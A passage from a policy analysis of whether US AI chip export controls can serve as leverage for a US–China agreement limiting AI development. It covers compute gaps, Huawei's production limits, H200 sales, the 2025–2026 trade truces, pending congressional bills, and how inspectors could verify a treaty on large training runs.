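McGuire doesn't explain his estimate of 18 to 24 months, but the growth rate he reports allows a rough check. At that rate, an 18-month gap corresponds to a compute disadvantage of about 8.6 times, and a 24-month gap to about 17.6 times. The disadvantage today is 2.6 times, so to reach those gaps Washington would have to cut the compute available to Chinese developers, relative to American ones, to between a third and a seventh of its present level.

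If the controls removed all the smuggled and rented compute in the table, China would have only the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that it made or imported legally. If Chinese firms rent only the lower-bound amount, this would roughly halve their compute and widen the gap to about 14 months. The gap would reach 18 months only if they now rent about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 24 months only if they rent more than 6 million. Both amounts are within the blog post's range, so McGuire could be right, but only if China rents far more than the lower bound.

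This check probably overstates the effect of the controls at first, because Washington can't remove chips that are already in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened the rules in 2023, according to AI Frontiers. But old chips quickly become less important, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Controls that stopped most new supply would therefore have a larger effect after two years than after six months. The check also leaves out McGuire's proposal to stop China from using American tools to make its own chips.

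It also treats compute as the only reason for the gap. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying American methods, chip controls will widen the gap by less. Gan's model, in which secrecy delays the follower more than hardware limits do, supports this. A gap of 18 to 24 months would probably also require American companies to guard their methods and models much better.

### Limits on Chinese chip production

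Huawei's main problem for the next two years is memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

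China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is projected to expand its production of high-bandwidth memory from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese memory. Nvidia could make nearly 100 million by then. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise Huawei's output to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

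Huawei is less short of the processors themselves. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI chips. But SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects this difference to last until at least 2030. Huawei's next chips will therefore rely on larger packages that hold more silicon, but Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. McGuire and Epoch AI both estimate that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

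Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap for some kinds of work, but distant chips in such a large system share slower connections.

Washington could make production harder still. Chung says China can still buy older ASML machines, and that some industry experts think these can make Huawei's AI chips. The MATCH Act would make allies restrict such sales. In September 2026, The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* reported that senators had added it to the annual defence bill, improving the MATCH Act's chances of becoming law.

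China's outlook improves after 2028 because its memory supply should keep growing. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could, in an optimistic case, make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This would be at most 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output, and Nvidia will probably be making more by 2030. The American lead in new chips would therefore peak around 2028 but still be large in 2030.

China is closer to the United States in running models than in training them, because running a model depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Huawei is less far behind on that measure. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the total memory bandwidth of the chips it produces would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028, while their total computing power would stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

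DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new chips in Inner Mongolia, but only to run its models, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not finish, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the models it counted from Chinese developers working alone were trained on Chinese chips.

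### Market share and the H200

Huawei and its Chinese rivals look much stronger when measured by their share of the Chinese market. In 2025, Chinese suppliers shipped 41 per cent of the AI cards sold in China, and Nvidia 55 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of the domestic AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 per cent, The Korea Times reported. For high-end AI chips alone, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) puts the Chinese share at nearly 90 per cent. In December 2025, TrendForce had forecast only about half, according to Tom's Hardware.

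These figures show that Chinese buyers depend less on American chips than they did, but they don't show that those buyers have enough chips. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, Chinese suppliers would have almost the whole market however few chips they made. Chinese suppliers can therefore have a high market share while the United States has a large compute lead. Their high share does weaken Washington's bargaining position, because companies that have adapted to Huawei's chips lose less if the controls stay.

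H200 sales to China could shrink the US compute lead faster than Huawei's chip production can. The rules that BIS issued in January 2026 allow Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, which could mean 2 million chips, according to AI Frontiers. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 2 million would provide more than twice the processing power of Huawei's expected output for the year. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

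*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the looser export rules cut the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures compare single chips, and the ratio of US to Chinese compute depends on how many chips China buys.

China has so far bought few H200 chips, although one forecaster had expected them to supply about 60 per cent of the compute it acquired in 2026. Beijing has discouraged purchases and let only a small number of companies buy the chips, in capped quantities, according to The Korea Times. Part of the US lead in 2026 therefore depends on a Chinese decision that Beijing could reverse.

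### Whether chips still limit what developers can do

Better algorithms can narrow the gap without more chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is profitable, but mainly because developers now improve models by using compute more efficiently. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It adds that countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and smaller models that need less advanced chips are often good enough for that.

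Defenders of the controls reply that the DeepSeek example is misleading. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 hours of chip time to train its V3 model, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Gregory Allen pointed out in 2025 testimony to Congress that this sum covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 paper.

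American companies can also adopt efficient methods, and they have more chips to use them on. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company with ten times its rival's compute keeps that tenfold advantage. More efficient methods therefore help China reach each level of ability sooner, but don't by themselves remove the American lead.

Chatham House is right that chip controls can't keep a capability from China forever. As methods improve, a task that needs a huge cluster today will need a much smaller one in a few years. But for leverage, the US only needs a lead that Beijing cares about during negotiations. Chatham House also recommends limits on the compute available for training powerful AI, which would make little sense if compute had stopped mattering.

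How much the lead matters depends on what Beijing cares about most. If it fears that the United States will be first to build an AI system with decisive military value, even a lead of a few months could alarm it. If it mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, good models that are eight months old may be enough, and the controls give Washington less to bargain with.

### Who gains by waiting

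A lead that both sides expect to shrink is worth most at the start. In the worked example from the previous section, suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race today, and both governments expect this to fall to 50 per cent in a few years. Suppose also that they see the same 20 per cent danger in racing and would split the gain from any deal evenly.

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
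|---|---|---|
| Deal today | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Deal after the lead has gone | 42.5 | 42.5 |

China gains 16 by waiting, and the United States loses 16. The race might end while China is still behind, in which case China expects only 4. But China should still wait unless it thinks the chance of that happening is more than about 42 per cent.

The expected decline in the US lead already weakens Washington's bargaining position. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the race ends before the lead declines, waiting is worth 0.8 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 34.8 to China. China will therefore reject any deal today that gives the United States more than about 58 per cent of the gains. If it expected the lead to last, it would accept a US share of up to 91 per cent. Washington could still get a deal by bargaining early, but it would have to offer China more than the present lead suggests.

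If both sides instead expect the lead to grow, China would want to settle before its position got worse, and the United States would want to wait. If the American chance of winning rose from 70 to 90 per cent, a later deal would be worth only 10.5 to China and 74.5 to the United States.

Epoch AI projects that China's share of new computing power is unlikely to recover before about 2028. Waiting out the controls therefore makes sense only if Chinese leaders think the AI race will still be undecided in the 2030s. If they expect the decisive advances sooner, they have a reason to negotiate now.

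Chinese leaders may be more optimistic about Chinese chips than Epoch AI is. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told The Korea Times that the biggest change since 2022 is Beijing's growing confidence in its efforts to make its own chips. If Chinese leaders believe the American lead is already shrinking, they will bargain as if it were, even while the measured lead grows.

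## Whether Washington can trade the controls away

Chinese leaders who believe that the American lead is real will still sign an agreement only if they expect the controls to stay when they refuse and to ease when they comply. Schelling illustrated the general point in 1966 with a gunman who threatens to shoot if his victim takes one more step. The victim has a reason to stop only if he expects that stopping will save him.

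Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, use Schelling's example to explain why US threats so often fail. Power makes a country's threats more believable, but it also makes it easier for the country to return with new demands, so others are less likely to believe its promises of restraint. The researchers tested this on a national sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States. Respondents were more willing to give in when both China's threat and its promise were believable. Making China stronger made its threat more believable and its promise less so, while a record of past restraint made the promise more believable. Americans' responses to a scenario are weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership decides, though any government under pressure could face the same problem.

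The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), he cites studies that put the success rate of US threats at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, depending on how they count. He gives three reasons why a government may expect punishment even if it gives way, and all of them could apply to China:

- **The pressure serves several demands.** BIS justifies the chip controls mainly by China's military. An agreement to limit AI development would leave that reason standing.
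- **Several parties can punish.** Congress can pass new restrictions whatever a president has promised, and the Netherlands and Japan have controls of their own.
- **Complying reveals information.** If China listed its data centres under an agreement, US officials could use the list to trace smuggled chips and tighten enforcement.

South Africa faced the first of these problems in the 1980s, when other governments pressed it to give up both apartheid and its nuclear weapons. Pauly found from the government's internal documents that its leaders expected no relief from sanctions if they gave up only the weapons. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid.

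### How much Beijing would have to trust Washington

The worked example shows how the threat and the promise interact. In the case that best suits the leverage argument, China sees no extra danger in racing and the controls raise the US chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent. Racing is then worth 23.5 to China and an equal deal 42.5. But if Washington broke its word after China had slowed down, China would have no chance of winning. That outcome is worth −5 to China, which is its expected loss from a catastrophe.

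If *q* is the chance that Washington keeps its word, China signs when 42.5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) is at least 23.5, so *q* must be at least 60 per cent. If a broken promise only halved China's chance of winning, a *q* of 43 per cent would be enough.

A bigger American lead lowers the trust that China needs to accept a deal, because refusing becomes worse for it. But Washington rejects an equal deal once its chance of winning passes 78 per cent, and at that point China still needs to be about 44 per cent sure that Washington will keep the deal. A bigger lead may also make China trust Washington less, if Cebul and colleagues are right that power undermines trust.

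The problem is worse if Beijing doubts that Washington will keep the controls without a deal. If Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Washington will drop them anyway, for reasons unrelated to AI, it puts the US chance of winning at 55 per cent, halfway between 40 and 70, and racing is worth 37.75 to it. It then has to be 90 per cent sure that Washington will keep its word before it signs, because it might get the chips without taking the risk of an agreement.

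### Two positions on whether the controls are for sale

Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the first controls as President Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". He had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. Not all of his colleagues agreed. In December 2024, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand", and her department had earlier proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800.

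The second Trump administration has treated some of the controls as something to sell or swap, although by September 2026 US officials were saying that security controls were not negotiable. A former official who served under both presidents told The Wire China in 2025 that the administration would do little on export controls until it had settled most of what the president wanted on trade.

For a bargain to work, Chinese leaders must believe that the controls will ease if they accept limits on AI and stay if they don't. If they believe Sullivan, they will expect the controls to stay whatever they do, so they gain nothing by accepting limits. If they look at the Trump administration's record, they will believe that the controls can ease, but they may also think that they can get relief by offering something they would rather give than limits on AI.

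### What Washington has exchanged

Between August 2025 and September 2026, Washington eased or suspended restrictions on four occasions.

| When | What Washington gave | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reversed its ban on sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip | 15 per cent of the revenue |
| Autumn 2025 | Suspended its affiliates rule for a year and a 24 per cent tariff | China suspended its newest rare-earth controls, its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and its own 24 per cent tariff |
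| December 2025 | Allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers | A claim to 25 per cent of any revenue |
| September 2026 | Extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027 | China did the same |

The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after BIS banned the H800. The administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again four months later. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the reversal would supply Beijing until it can make such chips itself. In return, Washington got a share of two American companies' sales. China made no promises and at most paid a higher price for the chips.

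The H200 decision worked the same way. BIS wrote it into its licensing policy in January 2026. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If most of the 880,000 were H200s, they would supply about as much processing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

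None of these chips had shipped by May, so Washington had earned nothing from its 25 per cent. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, as Eastland (2026) reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chinese demand had been weak, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases. Washington therefore conceded in principle that China may buy these chips, and got neither money nor a commitment in return.

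The autumn 2025 truce, which President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, was the only real swap between the two governments. A month earlier, BIS had issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms, to any company they own at least half of. Soon afterwards, Beijing broadened its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Both sides then suspended their new measures, Washington for a year. The affiliates rule was only about six weeks old, and Washington kept its older chip controls.

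Beijing imposed its older ban on gallium, germanium and antimony in December 2024, in retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chip and weapons makers need these materials, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. The ban gave Beijing a restriction of its own to trade against the chip controls.

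### The truce at the end of 2026

On 23 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and just before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce would be extended to 10 January. He said he wanted to see whether a bigger deal was possible, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The summit that followed produced plans to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, a working group on agriculture and a deal on US coal, The Straits Times reported in *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). It also produced plans for communication on AI, including a channel for serious incidents, but the two governments discussed AI separately from the trade terms, and the channel doesn't limit what either side builds.

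The remote-access rule of 16 November strained the truce. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. US officials had complained for months that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. China's commerce ministry responded to the new rule by accusing Washington of departing from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Washington says it only closed a loophole.

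Little came of the threat in the following week. On 24 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the ministry extended its suspension of the minerals ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher calling the extension a sign of goodwill. The ban on exports to US military users remains in force, as do the general licensing requirements. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, says in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China extended a suspension but did not dismantle its controls.

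By early December neither government had extended the truce beyond 10 January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. VOA expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If neither government acts, tariff relief and the pause on the newest rare-earth controls end on 10 January, and the minerals ban returns on 27 January.

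The longest suspension either side promised in the truce was one year, and the latest extensions are for two months. The pause Gan models lasts nineteen months under his baseline figures. Short suspensions suit two governments that don't trust each other, because each can end its suspension if the other does. But a country that slows its AI development for a year or more can't recover the lost time if the other side lets its half of the bargain lapse.

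### Whether this is proof of flexibility or wasted leverage

The record can be read as support for the leverage argument. Trump eased the chip controls twice in five months, although critics had long doubted that any president could do so in the face of congressional hostility to China. He also swapped a technology restriction for Chinese minerals in a deal that both sides mostly kept for its first year. The relief was also limited, since the administration still bans sales of the Blackwell chips, one generation more advanced than the H200, and of the newer Vera Rubin chips. China therefore still lacks what it probably wants most. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told NDTV Profit that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan.

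The remote-access rule gives the US another control to trade. Before BIS issued it, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, NDTV Profit reported. If enforcement works, relief from the rule could be worth more to Chinese developers than the H20 was.

The less favourable reading is that Washington is using its leverage for other things. China did not commit to limit AI in any of the four exchanges, and there is little sign that Washington asked it to in return for easing the controls. For the H20 and H200, Washington asked American companies for a share of their sales, and in the truce it used a new technology restriction to undo China's restrictions on minerals. Some officials told The Wire China that the chip deals were not a deliberate change of strategy. They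 blamed the loss of expert staff at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, which had left policy to the president's wishes.

The evidence fits the second reading better, but the loss may be temporary. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and officials can refuse further licences, so the US has lost little of its physical lead. The H20 and H200 decisions did more damage by giving Chinese leaders good reason to think they can get chips through lobbying by Nvidia or through trade deals. In the worked example, that belief raises the trust they need before they will accept limits on AI. The November rule may have weakened that belief, but it also gave them a reason to think that a truce doesn't protect them from new restrictions.

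China's minerals are a further obstacle. As long as Beijing can cut off supplies that American factories need, Washington has to use some of its concessions to keep them coming. Trump said in November that the United States would have everything it needed in ten months. NDTV Profit gives no evidence for this, but if he's right, Washington could save more of its technology controls for a bargain over AI from late 2027.

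### How Congress could limit what a president can promise

So far the administration has been able to change chip controls without Congress, because they are regulations. It can therefore ease them quickly and reimpose them just as quickly. In late 2026 Congress moved to write some of the controls into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century.

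The AI Overwatch Act matters most for leverage. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, as introduced in the House, would have made the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports to China. Congress could then have blocked the licence with a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. A president determined to honour a deal with China could still have vetoed the resolution, and Congress would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

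The later version is much stricter. According to Eastland, it would ban sales of Blackwell-quality chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, describing drafts that circulated in November, called the ban permanent. If the ban lasts 18 months and the bill becomes law in December, a president could not offer those chips before the middle of 2028. H200s fall below Blackwell quality, so a president could still trade them. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House added provisions that would also restrict Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

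The MATCH Act would direct US officials to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply American controls to foreign companies if necessary. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. Lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement that the companies get US permission. A president could therefore still offer China maintenance for its existing machines, but not new machines.

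The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would instead put the November rule on firmer legal ground, giving the administration something more secure to offer in a negotiation. It isn't among the three bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the defence package. The third of those bills is the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips.

The chances of the three bills improved quickly. The Senate's version of the defence bill contained them, but as late as 23 November the version passed by the House had no comparable provisions. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve them for the final text, Eastland reported the next day. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it. The White House had given lawmakers technical advice without endorsing the measures, and in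 2025 it had helped Nvidia remove a similar one, the GAIN AI Act. If the three bills fail this time, they may have another chance from January, when Democrats will control both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, supports the restrictions.

A ban in law would make the threat more believable, because Beijing could no longer hope to get Blackwell chips through a trade deal or Nvidia's influence with the president. Beijing would still have to trust American promises to limit US AI development, however. The ban would suit McGuire, who wants to keep the controls whatever happens in AI safety talks. But offering chips in exchange for limits would become harder, because the president could not deliver the most valuable chips without a new law.

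Iran shows how a president can get around part of this problem. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Obama administration worked with Congress on a law that limited how lawmakers could review sanctions relief. Pauly counts this among the steps that made Iran believe relief would come. But Congress never approved the agreement itself, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Chinese leaders would also be negotiating with Trump, and would have to expect a new president in January 2029.

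If Congress voted to ease the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI, no later president could legally restore the ban without new legislation. A president could still refuse individual licences, so the law would have to say what China was entitled to buy and for how long. Such a law would be hard to pass because it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and leaders of both parties in Congress now want tighter controls.

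## What a deal would have to verify and how much the controls supply

Even a president with full authority over the controls would gain little by trading them for a promise that nobody can check. A government that slowed its AI work while its rival secretly continued could lose the race, so both would want evidence that the other was complying. The fourth claim of the leverage argument is that enforcing the controls already produces some of that evidence.

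### What an inspector would need to know

If the two governments banned training runs above a certain size, inspectors verifying compliance would need to know how many advanced chips exist, who holds them, where they are and what they are computing.

The chip count has to be fairly exact. Meta could have trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 3,500 H100s in a year, so an inspector who had lost track of that many chips could not rule out a secret run of the same size. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough for about 80 to 460 such runs a year.

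A stricter limit on training would require tracking smaller numbers of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a thirty-eighth of what Meta used. At the speed Meta achieved, some 90 H100s could perform that many operations in a year. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, since 16 chips would need nearly six years to reach the limit.

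### Counting chips and finding them

New chips are the easiest to count because so few factories make them. Chipmakers know how many silicon wafers they processed for each customer, and memory makers know how many units they sold for use with the processors. Under an agreement, each chip could enter a registry when it left the factory, and its owner would report every sale or move. An inspector could compare the registry with the wafer and memory records, and ask questions if those records implied more chips than the owners had declared. This needs no new technology, but the inspector would have to see the books of SMIC and Huawei as well as TSMC and Nvidia.

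The two governments would have to declare their holdings of the millions of chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start checking these declarations immediately. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. The obstacle is access, because data centres hold some of the most valuable commercial secrets in either country.

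Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues would look for them with supply-chain records, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also lists infrared imaging, which can detect the heat of a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention.

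Location verification could replace some of the visits. In the version closest to use, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 45 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can delay a message from a nearby chip. The method can confirm that a chip is where its owner says, but a failed test only gives an inspector a reason to visit.

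The chip signs each reply with a secret key stored inside it. If someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the method has already worked in demonstrations on H100s. That is encouraging for catching smugglers, but a government would have more skill than most smugglers and could work on a chip in its possession for as long as it liked.

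### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who knows where a chip is still needs to find out what it is running. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for this, which they call compute accounting. The operator of a data centre logs every job its chips run, and the inspector confirms as much of the log as possible. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

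A data centre with 100,000 H100s can supply 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. To rule out a run the size of Meta's, which took about 31 million, an inspector has to account for at least 185 million of them, or 86 per cent. If ten such data centres could share one run, the inspector has to account for 98.6 per cent of their combined hours, because the unexplained hours across all ten must total less than 31 million.

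There are several ways to confirm a log:

- **Repeating jobs.** The inspector reruns a sample of the declared work and checks that the results match. This exposes the developer's code and data, so it has to happen on computers that both governments trust not to leak, and neither has built any.
- **Classifying jobs from outside.** Training uses power, memory and network links differently from other work. Ansari reports that software has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. If 5 per cent of the chip-hours in the example above slipped through, they would add up to a run the size of Meta's in about nine months.
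- **Limiting connections.** Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send very little. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code.
- **Metering on the chip.** An on-chip mechanism could count operations and report the total, or stop at a limit. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and software can reach them too easily for an inspector to rely on them.

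Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip metering, according to research Ansari cites, and it would take another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips. If they started in January 2027, metering would reach enough chips between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then the American lead in new chips will probably be past its peak, and more of the world's chips may come from factories outside American influence.

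Scher and Thiergart also concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed were not ready. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want a treaty to stop superintelligence, so they had no motive to exaggerate the difficulty. They remained hopeful because inspectors who can enter a building can do much of what the missing technology would do. Ansari adds that the hardware only has to show whether someone has tried to break into it, like the seals nuclear inspectors put on equipment.

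On this evidence, two governments could begin to check a limit on large training runs within months if they admitted each other's inspectors, though the checks would be crude and would compromise some secrecy. Without inspectors, they would have to wait most of a decade.

### What enforcing the controls produces

Export-control officials have been working on the first three of the inspector's questions for years. A licence application names the buyer, the product and the quantity. But the licence alone is an incomplete record, because the seller may not ship the chips that officials approve.

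Sellers and data centres also have to investigate their customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access calls for "robust due diligence" (quoted in Johnson), including on direct and indirect ownership. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists what a data centre now has to find out, such as who benefits from the computing when a middleman signs the contract and whether an approved use has changed since the chips were installed. The conditions for H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, require the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users.

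Few of the rule's provisions depend on what customers compute. The main one that does is the exemption for recommender systems, which excludes systems that contain generative models. A company that uses the exemption has to report on it, and the report should give BIS some information about the kind of work the company's chips do.

In 2024 BIS also tried something closer to an inspection system, a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operators had to certify how they would use the chips and report on them, and might have had to admit American officials, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). They could also lose the right to supply large amounts of computing power to countries of concern. A treaty inspector would want much the same powers, but under this programme only the US government did the inspecting.

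Investigations also provide information about how chips leave the legal supply chain. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia, now under scrutiny, came to about $12 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Two months later, the Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers would be among the most useful sources under a treaty because they can reveal things that no sensor would detect.

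Officials therefore know much more about a chip when it is sold than afterwards. Ansari notes that the controls rest on the assumption that someone can check where a chip goes next and who uses it, but provide no way to do so. Congress is trying to fill part of that gap with the Chip Security Act.

### The Chip Security Act

The Act would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version for the defence bill in June 2026. Under the text in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement. It could accept any of these:

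- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips
- timed messages between the chip and a landmark, as described above
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

Commerce could vary the method by region and buyer. It could also record the location and current user of every exported chip and require companies to supply that information. Two years after enactment, and then every year for three years, it would have to report on better mechanisms, including what it would cost to defeat them at scale. It could require the better ones up to two years after an assessment.

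The Act does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, features that stop a chip from working outside an approved area, or kill switches that would let someone disable a chip remotely. It also does not direct Commerce to apply the Act's rules to chips inside the United States.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier text of the Act in March, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports that its terms changed little when congressional leaders cleared it for the final defence bill. If it becomes law in December 2026, the first tracking requirement will be due by December 2027 and the first set of improvements by around the end of 2030.

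In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, makes two criticisms of the March text that also apply to the June text. The Act asks for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. It also makes the record of chips optional, although Rehman thinks such a record could help verify a treaty later.

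In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia staff told him privately during technical discussions that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

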